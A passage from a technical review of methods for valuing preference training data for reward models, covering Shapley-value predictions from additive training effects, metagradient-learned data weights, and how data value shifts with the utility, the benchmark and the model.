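where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_i$ is the model trained only on source $i$. The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the original model favours one response by a log-probability gap of 1. Training on the first source alone raises the gap to 3, and training on the second source alone lowers it to 0. The changes are +2 and −1, so the predicted gap after training on both is $1 + 2 - 1 = 2$. Nine training runs therefore give predictions for all 511 sets.

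The proof assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of the expected loss, and that this minimum determines the gap between any two responses to a prompt. Neither holds exactly in practice. When every label for a pair favours the same response, the DPO loss has no minimum and the gap keeps growing, as in the ten-vote example after both dissenting votes were removed. The study's main experiments avoid this problem by using IPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed target for the gap. A source also contains no comparisons for most prompts outside its own subject, so its effect on those prompts depends on how the network generalises.

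### How accurate are the predictions?

Tamine and colleagues tested the predictions on four language models with 135 million to about four billion parameters. They trained on sets of three, six and nine sources, using three orders for each set. They measured the average absolute difference between the predicted log-probability gaps and those of the trained models on 512 held-out pairs.

To judge whether a difference was large, they also trained on each set three times in the same order, changing only the random seed. They call the average difference between these runs the retraining floor. In all 36 comparisons, the predictions differed from the trained models by at most twice the floor. Changing the order of the sources also made a difference of at most twice the floor. They repeated the tests with DPO on the two smallest models and found a similar pattern.

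This is good agreement for a method that skips 502 training runs, but a difference of twice the floor is more than noise. If the prediction is about as noisy as one training run, a ratio of 2 implies a systematic error of roughly $\sqrt{2^2 - 1} = 1.7$ times the floor, which averaging over more seeds would not remove. The effect of this error on the Shapley values is unknown, because errors for similar sets may partly cancel and the study did not compare the estimated values with values from retraining. For four sources, that comparison would take only 15 training runs per seed.

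### The values of nine UltraFeedback sources

The nine sources are parts of UltraFeedback, divided by where the prompts came from. They include ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT; UltraChat, a collection of AI-written dialogues; and four parts of FLAN, which turns standard language tasks into instructions. For each prompt, Tamine and colleagues paired the highest-scored response with the lowest.

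The addition rule can score a complete response, but it can't efficiently generate one, because the probability of each next word would depend on every possible continuation. The researchers therefore had the original model write 16 responses of at most 64 tokens (words or parts of words) to each test prompt. For each set of sources, they picked the response with the highest predicted score. Three outside reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, GRM and UltraRM, then rated the chosen responses, and the researchers used the average rating as the set's utility.

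The three reward models gave broadly similar values. Sources with a large positive value under one usually had a positive value under the others, and several were close to zero under all three. Most of the FLAN parts had small values. ShareGPT and UltraChat had values clearly different from the other sources' mainly under UltraRM. Agreement with UltraRM is weaker evidence than agreement with an unrelated judge would be, because UltraFeedback's developers trained UltraRM partly on UltraFeedback.

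The values diverged more in the first version of the study, which used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. ShareGPT had the highest value for helpfulness. Evol-Instruct, a set of instructions that an AI had made more complex, also improved helpfulness but had the most negative value for harmlessness.

A source can have a small value even if its pairs are good. The researchers kept the sources at their original sizes, so each value depends on both the quality and the number of pairs. The test also measures only how well the trained model chooses among 16 short responses from the original model, so a source would get no credit for teaching the model to write something new.

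These results also provide little direct evidence about human preferences or reward models. The labels in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites only 59 to 68% agreement with human judgements. The study trains language models on the sources and uses reward models to evaluate the outcome. The method could address the question here more directly if the utility were the pairwise accuracy of the implicit reward on human-labelled pairs. The addition rule already supplies the margins needed for this.

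### What happens to a duplicate?

The addition rule has a more basic problem with overlapping sources. If B is a copy of A, each changes the log-probabilities by $f$, so the rule predicts a change of $2f$ for the two together. But training on the pooled data has the same best model as training on A alone, because repeating every pair in a dataset doubles the total loss without moving its minimum.

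Suppose that 80% of the labels in A favour one of two responses. After training on A until the loss reaches its minimum, the implicit margin is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ and the predicted probability of that response is 0.80. Under the addition rule, including B doubles the margin to 2.77 and raises the probability to 0.94. With pooled training, the probability stays at 0.80 because the share of labels is still 80%. If 80% of people in the target set also prefer that response, the addition rule raises the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.62. B would seem harmful, although it would have no effect in pooled training.

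The addition rule can also make a duplicate seem helpful. Suppose the original model gives the worse of two responses a log-probability 3 higher than the better one, and training on A shifts the gap by 2 towards the better one. The model still ranks the worse response higher. Under the addition rule, A and its duplicate B together shift the gap by 4, which puts the better response ahead. The Shapley value would then divide between A and B a gain that pooled training on them would never produce.

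Sources that overlap only partly raise the same concern. If all nine sources train the model to prefer detailed answers, the addition rule adds up nine versions of that preference, whereas a model trained on the pooled data would learn it from all nine sets of examples at once. So the method is least trustworthy for redundant sources, which are what make the Shapley value useful.

Tamine and colleagues compared sequential with pooled training in an appendix, but only for the smallest language model. The table gives the largest difference between the two methods as a multiple of the difference between repeated runs of the same method. The last column shows how often the two trained models preferred different responses in the held-out pairs.

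| Number of sources | Difference relative to retraining | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 1.28 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 1.43 | 3.0% |

The differences are small, but they grow with the number of sources. Opposite preferences on 3% of pairs could change accuracy by up to three points. By comparison, removing either the human labels or the filtered GPT-4 labels from the full mixture in the CHEEMS ablations changed accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points.

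The appendix compares sequential training with pooled training, but the study never compared the addition rule's predictions directly with pooled training. For nine sources and the smallest model, the predictions differed from sequential training by at most 2 times the retraining difference, and sequential training differed from pooled training by at most 1.43 times that difference. The predictions can therefore differ from pooled training by at most about 3.4 times the retraining difference. This limit applies only to the sources in the study, which were separate groups of prompts, none a copy of another.

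## Do learned weights work better than removing data?

Most of the methods described so far either keep a preference pair or delete it, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of 1 or 0. Weights can also take other values, such as 0.3 or 1.7. Driss and colleagues learned a weight for every training pair and compared the resulting reward models with models trained on selected pairs. In this comparison, the most direct one on human preference data, learned weights did better. On held-out science, mathematics and coding pairs, the loss was 0.578 with learned weights and 0.619 with the best selection method. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from weighting rather than from better estimates of each pair's effect.

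### A gradient through training

The aim is to find the weights that give the lowest target loss after a model trains with them. Improving the weights by gradient descent requires the metagradient, which is the derivative of the target loss with respect to each weight, taken through the whole training run.

Suppose a reward model's only parameter is the gap between the rewards of responses A and B, which starts at 0. Training takes two steps, each on a single vote for A, with a learning rate of 1. Each step raises the gap by the vote's weight times $1-p$, where $p$ is the current probability of A. With both weights at 1, the first step raises the gap to 0.5. Now $p$ is 0.62, so the second step adds only 0.38, and the gap ends at 0.88.

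TracIn would credit the first vote with its full step of 0.5. But if the first step were smaller, the second would be larger and make up part of the difference. Differentiating through both steps accounts for this and gives the first vote 0.38. Retraining without that vote also lowers the final gap by 0.38.

For a real reward model, the calculation runs backwards from the last training step to the first and needs the model's state at every step. Storing every state would take too much space, so Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, save a few and rerun parts of training to recover the others. For 1,000 steps, this can take as few as four runs of training and on the order of 30 saved states. They also had to modify the training because, in ordinary training, a tiny change in the weights can change the result erratically, and the metagradients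 were often infinite.

*MAGIC* applies the same calculation to data attribution. When every weight is 1, the metagradient is the exact slope that influence functions approximate. Computing it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once, but covers every training pair. The metagradient can also predict the effect of removing any subset, because the same slopes apply whichever pairs are removed (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026). *MAGIC*'s predictions were less accurate for removing 20% of the data than for removing 1%. The slope changes as the weights move away from 1, so large changes in the weights require recomputing it along the way.

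### How the weights are learned

Metagradient descent does this in a loop. It starts with every weight at 1, trains the model, computes the metagradient and updates each weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the target loss after training and $\eta$ is the step size. The update gives less weight to pairs that raise the target loss and more weight to pairs that lower it. The loop then trains the model again with the new weights.

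Updating the weights only once per full training run would be slow. Driss and colleagues therefore split each run into segments, usually ten. For 155,577 pairs in batches of 128, a run takes about 1,215 steps, so a segment has about 120. After each segment, they compute how the weights used in it affected the target loss at that point, update those weights and continue training. One run therefore provides as many updates as it has segments. At the end of the run, they reset the model but keep the weights. However, a segment's metagradient doesn't account for what happens in later segments. Very short segments worked much worse, including the one-step segments used in some earlier methods.

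A separate weight for each pair is no help with pairs collected later. For those, Driss and colleagues learned a rule that predicts the weight from the text. A frozen embedding model turns the prompt and the two responses into 1,536 numbers each, and the rule computes

$$w = \ln\left(1 + e^{a \cdot x + b}\right)$$

where $x$ holds the 4,608 numbers, and $a$ and $b$ are learned. On a base of 45,000 human pairs, this rule had about a tenth as many parameters as there were pairs, but it gave a similar test loss over three random seeds. It also worked on new pairs and for larger models.

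The rule adds up separate contributions from the prompt and each response, so it can't account for whether a response fits its prompt. Since it did about as well as individual weights, much of the benefit probably comes from favouring certain kinds of pair rather than finding individual bad labels.

### The comparison with selection

For the main comparison, Driss and colleagues trained a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters on 155,577 human preferences from Arena. The target set had 6,796 STEM pairs, labelled by qualified annotators or by checking mathematical correctness, and the test set had another 6,796. They scored the training pairs against the target set using TRAK, influence functions and TracIn separately. For each method, they kept the best-scoring pairs, varying the share kept from 10% to 99%, and repeated them to fill the original number of training steps.

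| Method | Test loss, 10% kept | Test loss, 90% kept | Shorter response preferred, 10% kept | Shorter response preferred, 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 | 45.3% | 40.1% |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 | 57.2% | 41.3% |
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 | 80.6% | 41.7% |

Learned weights lowered the loss more than removing data with TRAK, which worked best when only a tenth of the data was discarded. The loss was about 0.57 with learned weights, about 0.62 with TRAK's selection, and about 0.68 for the unweighted model, which was barely better than always predicting 50% (0.693). Because the measure is loss, some of the improvement may come from better-calibrated margins rather than from ranking more pairs correctly.

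Each selection result comes from one random seed, but the learned weights also had the lowest loss on three other training sets, by margins of 0.025 to 0.033. The order of the methods is therefore fairly secure, though the size of the lead is less certain. In a separate experiment with the same training and target data, the learned weights reached a loss of 0.557 rather than 0.578, a difference half as large as their lead over TRAK.

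The last two columns show that annotators preferred the shorter response in 40.3% of all training pairs, but in 80.6% of the tenth that TracIn kept. The paper's main text describes this as a drift towards longer responses, but the counts in its appendix show a drift towards shorter ones. The main text's explanation also fits the counts. A reward model trained on such pairs may learn that shorter is better and then make confident mistakes when the longer response is preferred.

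But length can't be the whole explanation, because TRAK's selection was much closer to the full data in length and its loss still rose to 1.023. With only 10% of the pairs, the model also trains on each pair ten times, so it may memorise them.

Learning weights takes more compute than a single round of selection. On 77,000 human pairs, the learned weights needed 58.3 GPU-hours to beat every other method that used the same or less compute, reaching a loss of 0.635. On 30,000 human pairs mixed with 10,000 from bots, they needed 48.8 GPU-hours and reached a loss of 0.637. But the figures for selection understate the compute it used, because they cover only scoring the pairs and retraining once. They leave out training the models that supplied the gradients and trying 11 different shares of the data.

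### Better weights or better estimates?

The methods differ both in how they estimate each pair's value and in how they use the estimates. The selection methods score the pairs once, using approximate gradients, and then delete some of them. Metagradient descent computes more accurate gradients, recalculates them as the weights change, and can give a pair partial weight. These effects could be separated by deleting the pairs with the lowest learned weights and retraining with all the remaining weights at 1. If that model did as well as the one trained with the learned weights, the advantage would come from the better estimates.

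Other work suggests that metagradients are useful for selection too. Engstrom and colleagues used them to choose how many copies of each example to include, with zero copies meaning deletion. They trained a two-billion-parameter language model on instruction data, and it scored 36.7% on a reasoning test, against 35.2% both for all the data and for LESS, an earlier gradient-based selection method. On a knowledge test, it scored 42.5%, against 41.2% for all the data and 41.8% for LESS. *DataRater* (2025) trained a model with metagradients to estimate the value of text for pretraining, then used its scores to filter the data. This reduced training compute by up to 46.6%, after counting the compute used for filtering.

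Driss and colleagues' theory also concerns selection. They prove results for linear regression in which half the training labels have a small error tied to an irrelevant feature. More data doesn't average this error away, and training further on a few target examples can't fully undo it. Choosing the subset with the lowest target loss removes it as the dataset grows. But the proof gives every example a weight of 0 or 1 and assumes that one can find the best subset of a given size. It therefore supports using a target set to choose data, but doesn't show that weighting works better than deletion.

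The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Driss, Yejin Huh and Andrew Ilyas work at Hiddenweights, a company that aims to automate training data and reward modelling. The other four are affiliated with Arena, which supplied the human data and the bot flags. Arena earns money from paid evaluations for AI developers, according to LMArena (2026), the company's name at the time. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that annualised revenue from this business had reached $100 million by June 2026. Ilyas also co-wrote *MAGIC* and the paper on metagradient descent, so an independent replication would be valuable. The comparison with TRAK used only the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which is very small by current standards.

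### Bots and synthetic labels

Driss and colleagues next tested whether learned weights could handle harmful data without labels showing which pairs were harmful. They mixed the 10,000 bot-flagged pairs with between 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary human pairs. The target set was expert-level Arena preferences. Without learned weights, the bot data could make the reward model worse, especially when it was a large share of the mixture. Learning weights restored performance in almost all the mixtures, and the bot pairs' weights fell during learning.

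However, little of the advantage over selection depends on the bot pairs. In the STEM experiments, the lead over TRAK was 0.028 with the 10,000 bot pairs in the mixture and 0.025 without them.

The experiment with synthetic labels used 45,000 pairs labelled by people and 110,000 different pairs labelled by Gemini 3 Flash. Without learned weights, the human pairs alone gave the lowest loss on the expert test set. The Gemini pairs alone did badly, and the mixture fell in between. With learned weights, the Gemini pairs alone came close to the human pairs, and the mixture did best of all.

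Plain mixing hurt partly because Gemini supplied 71% of the pairs, which gave its labels more than twice the influence of the human labels on the average loss. Gemini agreed with the human choice on 68% of the Arena pairs, not far below the 73% agreement among the InstructGPT labellers. But an AI judge may make the same choice every time on pairs where people would disagree.

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A for a certain kind of prompt, and the two sources cover such prompts in proportion to their sizes. The table shows what a reward model would predict if Gemini always chose A or always chose B. The expected loss is for the human population, and its lowest possible value is 0.61, at a prediction of 0.70.

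| Gemini's choice | Weight of Gemini's labels | Predicted probability of A | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Always A | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Always B | 1 | 0.20 | 1.18 |
| Always B | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Gemini's labels raise the loss even when they match the majority, because they make the reward model overconfident. Giving these labels a low weight removes most of the harm, whether or not they match the majority.

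The extra Gemini pairs probably became useful because learned weights can keep the Gemini labels that help to predict experts' choices and give the others less weight. The Gemini pairs also contain prompts and responses that the human pairs lack. A low weight on every Gemini label would limit the damage, but it wouldn't explain how the mixture beat the human pairs alone.

Whether the Gemini pairs helped or hurt the reward model therefore depended on the training method. Removing them improved the model when all weights were 1 and made it worse when the weights were learned. A developer who ran the ablation only with ordinary training would have discarded a source that was useful with learned weights.

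The expert test set has only 547 pairs, so small differences on it are uncertain. If the losses of individual pairs had a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, the standard error of their average would be about 0.017 on the expert test set and 0.005 on the STEM test set.

### How to spend the target pairs

Learning weights requires a target set of pairs with good labels, and those pairs can't then be used for ordinary training. To compare the two uses, Driss and colleagues added STEM pairs to about 33,000 human pairs from Arena. They tried using all the STEM pairs for training, all of them as the target set, or 250 as the target set and the rest for training.

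The split gave the lowest test loss at every number of STEM pairs tested, from a quarter of the 6,796 to all of them, so the 250 pairs were more useful for learning weights than as extra training data.

Learned weights can easily overfit a small target set, because there can be far more weights than target pairs. With all 155,577 human pairs and 3,000 expert target pairs, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones raised it while continuing to improve the fit to the target set. Engstrom and colleagues saw signs of the same problem when they fitted 270,679 example counts to a few target examples. Driss and colleagues used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop updating the weights.

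The target doesn't have to be a loss on preference pairs. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues chose weights to make a reward model rank language models correctly. They averaged the rewards of each language model's responses and compared the resulting order with the order implied by Arena users' votes. Ranks change in jumps, so the researchers used a smooth substitute. If $s_i$ is the average reward of language model $i$, its approximate rank is

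$$1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma\left(\frac{s_j - s_i}{\tau}\right)$$

A language model adds nearly 1 to the rank if its average is much higher and almost nothing if its average is much lower. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply this amount changes with the average. The table shows the results for language models held out from training.

| Loss used for training | Target used for the weights | Rank correlation | Average error in rank |
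|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | No learned weights | 0.541 | 7.91 |
| Bradley–Terry | Bradley–Terry loss | 0.565 | 7.67 |
| Bradley–Terry | Ranking | 0.625 | 7.31 |
| Ranking | No learned weights | 0.325 | 9.05 |

Using the ranking to choose the weights worked best, but training directly on it worked badly. The first three methods kept the same order when the researchers repeated the test on nine other groups of held-out language models, with median correlations of 0.83, 0.88 and 0.95.

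### What does a low weight mean?

Metagradient descent chooses all the weights together, and each one is right only in combination with the others. A learned weight therefore doesn't measure the value of a single pair, and a pair with a weight near 0 isn't necessarily safe to delete.

A pair can have a weight of zero even though removing it alone would raise the target loss. In the earlier example, eight of the ten votes were for A and two were for B. If the people in the target set also split 80 to 20, leaving every weight at 1 gives the lowest possible target loss, 0.50. Giving one vote for B a weight of 0 and the other a weight of 2 produces the same model. But deleting the vote that had a weight of 0 and leaving the rest at 1 raises the loss to 0.53.

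Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, show more generally that the best weights are not unique. If a share $q$ of the labels favours A, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of the labels for A and for B, the best margin for A is

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \ln\frac{w_A}{w_B}$$

The reward model depends only on the ratio of the weights. If 90% of the target set preferred A, each vote for A among the ten would need 2.25 times the weight of each vote for B. The weights for A and B could then be 1 and 0.44, or 2.25 and 1. Both pairs produce the same reward model, although the votes for B have a low weight only in the first.

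A pair may also have a low weight because similar pairs have high ones. The penalty for repetition that Min and colleagues derive for GRASP grows with the weights of similar examples.

In the comparison with TRAK, Driss and colleagues used only the sign of each metagradient, so a weight moved up or down by 0.1 at each update. The weights therefore show how consistently a pair helped or hurt. A pair that does slight harm at every update ends up with the same weight as one that does great harm at every update.

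The effect of a weight also depends on how long training lasts. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights affect a neural network early in training but matter less and less over repeated passes through the data, provided the network can fit all its training labels. Driss and colleagues trained for a single pass, so the same weights might have much less effect in a longer run.

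Qu and colleagues independently tested whether learned weights identify bad labels. They flipped some labels in two datasets, the TL;DR summaries and HH-RLHF, and then trained Llama 2 7B on them with DPO. A small network predicted each pair's weight from the implicit rewards of its two responses. They used a consistency check instead of a labelled target set. The model should prefer the same response after the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. The table gives the average learned weights.

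| Dataset | Labels flipped | Average weight, correct labels | Average weight, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| TL;DR | 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| TL;DR | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 |

"Correct" here means only that the researchers didn't flip the label. The weights separated correct labels from flipped ones well on TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, but hardly at all on HH-RLHF with 40% flipped. Even in the second case, an AI judge preferred the weighted model's responses 41% of the time and ordinary DPO's only 17% of the time. Because correct and flipped labels had such similar average weights there, the improvement probably has little to do with recognising flipped labels. It may come from lower weights overall, which also make training gentler.

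## How much does a subset's value depend on the test and on the model?

Leave-one-out effects, influence scores, Shapley values and learned weights all depend on the choice of utility. Diehl and Wilson show that two developers who choose different utilities can train the same final model, agree that it beats every alternative, and still assign very different values to its training data. The values also depend on the model being trained, since a preference pair that improves one reward model can make another worse.

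### Several utilities for one final model

Diehl and Wilson's argument applies to the leave-one-out effect, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. Computing the Shapley and Banzhaf values requires a utility for many subsets that nobody intends to use, including very small ones.

The usual training method may not work on small subsets. Ordinary linear regression with 100 input variables, for example, has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records. An analyst valuing 1,000 records could switch to a form of regression that works on the small subsets, or treat those subsets as empty. Neither choice changes the model trained on all 1,000 records. By default, the data valuation package OpenDataVal ignores subsets of fewer than five examples, whatever the dataset.

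Such a rule would change the Shapley values in the earlier example of three sources, where B is a copy of A. Those values were 5 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C. If the developer decides that nobody would use a reward model trained on a single source, and gives all such models the utility of no data, 50%, the values of A and B fall to 4.33 and the value of C rises to 7.33. The values still add up to 16, and the final model is still 66% accurate.

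The scale of the score is also open to choice. Any increasing function of a score ranks all models in the same order, but it changes the size of the gains between them. Take three other sources, X, Y and Z. With three sources, the difference between the Shapley values of X and Y is

$$\phi_X - \phi_Y = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(X) - v(Y)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(X \cup Z) - v(Y \cup Z)\big]$$

Suppose accuracy is 64% with X alone, 60% with Y alone, 88% with X and Z, and 91% with Y and Z. X is then worth half a percentage point of accuracy more than Y. But a developer might prefer to count every halving of the error rate as equal progress, which makes the utility $-\ln(1 - \text{accuracy})$. X's value minus Y's is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{40}{36} - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{12}{9} = -0.09$, so Y is worth more. Changing the scale can't change the order of leave-one-out effects, because they all compare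 a smaller dataset with the same full one.

The third choice is how to weight different kinds of error. In the WildReward ablations, the 572 corrected labels raised accuracy by 61.9 points on prompts that call for a refusal and lowered it by 25.0 points on harmless prompts. If the utility gives weight $w$ to prompts that call for a refusal and $1-w$ to harmless prompts, the corrections contribute $61.9w - 25.0(1-w)$ points, which is positive only if $w$ is above about 0.29.

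### How far the values move, and who can exploit it

Diehl and Wilson measured these effects on three classification and two regression datasets, using simple linear models. They varied one choice at a time: the size below which a subset counts as no data (up to 10% of the dataset), whether to take the square root of the average squared error, and the penalty for a false positive relative to a missed positive (between 1 and 1.5).

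On a credit dataset, changing only the size threshold could move the median example's Shapley value by about five times the average value, and for some examples the range was 15 times the average. Across all datasets and choices, 2 to 5% of examples were in the lowest-valued tenth under some utilities but not others. A developer who deletes the lowest tenth would therefore be choosing a large share of the deleted examples fairly arbitrarily.

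The Banzhaf value gave much more stable rankings than the Shapley value when the size threshold changed. With nine sources, the Shapley value puts 1/9 of its weight on a source's gain when no other source is present, while the Banzhaf value puts only 1/256 there. For the other two choices, the Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as the Shapley rankings. None of the datasets contained preference pairs, and the values of whole sources may change less than those of single examples.

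A biased valuer could compute the values under many defensible utilities and publish the results that most favour a chosen supplier. This takes little extra work because most of the computation goes into training, and the same trained models can be reused for every utility. To try every size threshold, the valuer only has to store the average utility at each subset size and recombine the averages. If the error weights can vary over a continuous range, the valuer only has to check the two ends, because a supplier's total value is a linear function of the relative weight given to false positives.

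As remedies, Diehl and Wilson suggest that the parties could agree on the utility, record how it was chosen, or follow rules for their field that limit the options. They add that an honest valuer can use the same search to find out which values are fragile.

One could answer their criticism by reporting the values under several utilities. Tamine and colleagues did this by using three reward models as judges, and Diehl and Wilson praise a study of chest X-rays that repeated its valuation with other test sets and model designs. Trying another test set or weighting requires no retraining, so there is little excuse for reporting only one. A range of values is enough for some decisions, such as dropping a source that does harm under every reasonable utility, but not for setting a payment, which has to be a single number. A biased valuer could also choose which utilities to report, so the parties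 should agree on the list before anyone computes the values.

### When the benchmark favours a source

A public benchmark can also favour some training data over others, even though the reward model's developer didn't design it. Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench for this reason in their study of HelpSteer3-Preference. In RewardBench's mathematics section, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and the wrong ones put it under a heading, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the format. Some of the labels in the Chat Hard section come from GPT-4, so that section favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements.

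Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) give evidence for the second problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They compared their own reward model, trained on human labels, with the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model, whose training data includes some GPT-4 judgements. The table shows percent accuracy on the six parts of Chat Hard.

| Part of Chat Hard | Source of the labels | NVIDIA model | Skywork model |
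|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Manual | People | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | People | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| LLMBar Natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 |
| MT-Bench Hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

Combining the small parts shows a clear pattern. The Skywork model got three more pairs right than the other model out of 280 with human labels, and 23 more out of 176 with GPT-4 labels. The two models also differ in size and in most of their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-4's judgements. However, if the Skywork model were generally better at spotting deceptive answers, that advantage should also have appeared in the Manual and Neighbor parts, which contain deceptive answers too.

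In the Skywork-Reward ablation, selecting pairs raised both the Chat Hard score and the share of data from OffsetBias, the source that contains GPT-4's judgements. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from matching GPT-4's preferences more closely.

RewardBench has also become too easy to measure small contributions. The best reward models exceed 95% accuracy. At 95%, a data source that removes a tenth of the remaining errors adds only half a point, while the sampling error on the benchmark's 2,985 pairs is about 0.4 points.

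### Two newer benchmarks disagree

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench and JudgeBench instead, and removed each of the four parts of HelpSteer3-Preference in turn. JudgeBench tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. All the reward models in the table are Bradley–Terry models built on Llama 3.3 70B, and the scores are percentages.

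| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Without general tasks | 77.2 | 70.3 |
| Without science and mathematics | 77.1 | 70.3 |
| Without code | 76.6 | 70.9 |
| Without the multilingual part | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Multilingual part only | 82.4 | 69.4 |

Removing the data on general tasks, science or code lowers the score on RM-Bench and raises it on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench gains are weak evidence, because that benchmark has only 350 pairs, so a two-point gain is a difference of seven pairs. Removing the multilingual data raises the RM-Bench score by 1.4 points and the JudgeBench score by 4.8, so its leave-one-out effect is negative on both. Yet training on the multilingual data alone gives the highest RM-Bench score of all.

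The value of the multilingual part also depends on the difficulty of the test pairs. In RM-Bench, a pair is easy if the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and hard if the reverse is true. The reward model trained on the three English parts was 92.1% accurate on easy pairs and 71.1% on hard ones, while the multilingual model scored 86.5% and 80.0%. On a test with only easy and hard pairs, the English model would score higher if more than 61% of the pairs were easy. Annotators preferred the longer response in just under 60% of the Arena pairs that Driss and colleagues used, which is close to that threshold, so a small change in the mixture could change which source seems better.

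The code data is the clearest example of a source that can be valuable for a purpose the test doesn't measure. A reward model trained only on this data scored 65.5% on RM-Bench's code section, while one trained only on science and mathematics data scored 68.5%. Wang and colleagues had asked their annotators to reward helpful comments and good coding style as well as correct code, but the benchmark's labels depend only on whether the code works.

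### Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Many developers want a reward model for reinforcement learning, so they care about its accuracy mainly as a sign of how good the resulting language model will be. Wang and colleagues tested this connection by training Llama 3.3 70B with three reward models, one of which was the earlier NVIDIA model from *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Arena Hard and WildBench use AI judges to rate the trained language model's responses.

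| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | – | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| English parts | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| Earlier NVIDIA model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 | 58.9 |

The reward model with the best RM-Bench score produced the weakest of the three language models, which scored 17 points below the best on Arena Hard. A developer who valued data by RM-Bench accuracy would therefore have chosen the wrong source. JudgeBench does better because it ranks the English reward model first, but it wrongly ranks the multilingual one above the earlier NVIDIA one.

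The three runs differed in their prompts as well as their reward models. Each run used prompts from its own reward model's training data, so the multilingual run used different prompts and languages from the others. The AI judges may also favour long, formatted responses, as the English model does. The two reward models that trained the best language models both scored about 92% on RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the correct response has the advantage in style. If the judges favour style, they would rate the multilingual run's language model lower because its reward model is less influenced by style.

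Accuracy was also an incomplete guide in the RewardBench 2 study and in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. In the latter, selecting pairs with large margins improved the language models but hardly changed the reward models' accuracy.

One reason is that accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while reinforcement learning also uses their sizes. The method in the HelpSteer3 experiment compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If four responses get rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best one exceeds the average of the rest by 2, and this difference determines how strongly training pushes the language model towards it. If they get 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the order is the same but the difference is only 0.2. Multiplying every reward by ten would fix this, but a single multiplier can't even out rewards that are widely spread on chat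 prompts and narrowly spread on mathematics prompts. The language model would then improve mostly at chat, even if the reward model ranked both kinds of response perfectly.

The training algorithm matters as well. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used one reward model to train the same language model with two algorithms. Its Arena Hard score rose from 55.7 to 58.6 with PPO, a widely used method, and to 85.0 with REINFORCE, a simpler one. Measured by the language model's gain in score, the preference data would seem ten times as valuable with REINFORCE.

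Pairwise accuracy is therefore a reasonable utility when the reward model is used to compare responses, provided the test pairs resemble the ones it will compare. For reinforcement learning, a developer can use accuracy to rule out bad sources with little compute, but should check the most promising mixtures by training language models with them.

### The same data, a different model

Changing the kind of reward model can reverse a source's contribution even when the data and the test stay the same. Wang and colleagues also trained generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. Adding the multilingual part to the three English parts lowered the Bradley–Terry model's JudgeBench score from 73.7 to 68.9, but raised the generative model's from 73.4 to 75.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that generative models adapt better to the different subsets. However, the two kinds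 of model also had different base models. The generative model's gain of 1.7 points is only six pairs, so it could be noise, though the Bradley–Terry model's loss is less likely to be.

Zhang and colleagues, who selected pairs from the middle of the influence ranking, go further and conclude that the quality of a preference pair depends on the model as well as the data. A pair's influence can change with what the model already predicts. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the longer of two responses. A model that puts this figure at 50% improves if it trains on a pair in which the longer response won. A model that puts it at 80% already overestimates the preference for length, so training on the same pair makes it worse.

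The first piece of evidence is that models in the same family, such as the three sizes of Pythia, shared more of their selected pairs than models from different families. The selections do differ between models, but some of the difference may be noise, because influence estimates also vary between training runs of a single model. The comparison therefore needs a baseline in which pairs are selected twice for the same model, using different random seeds.

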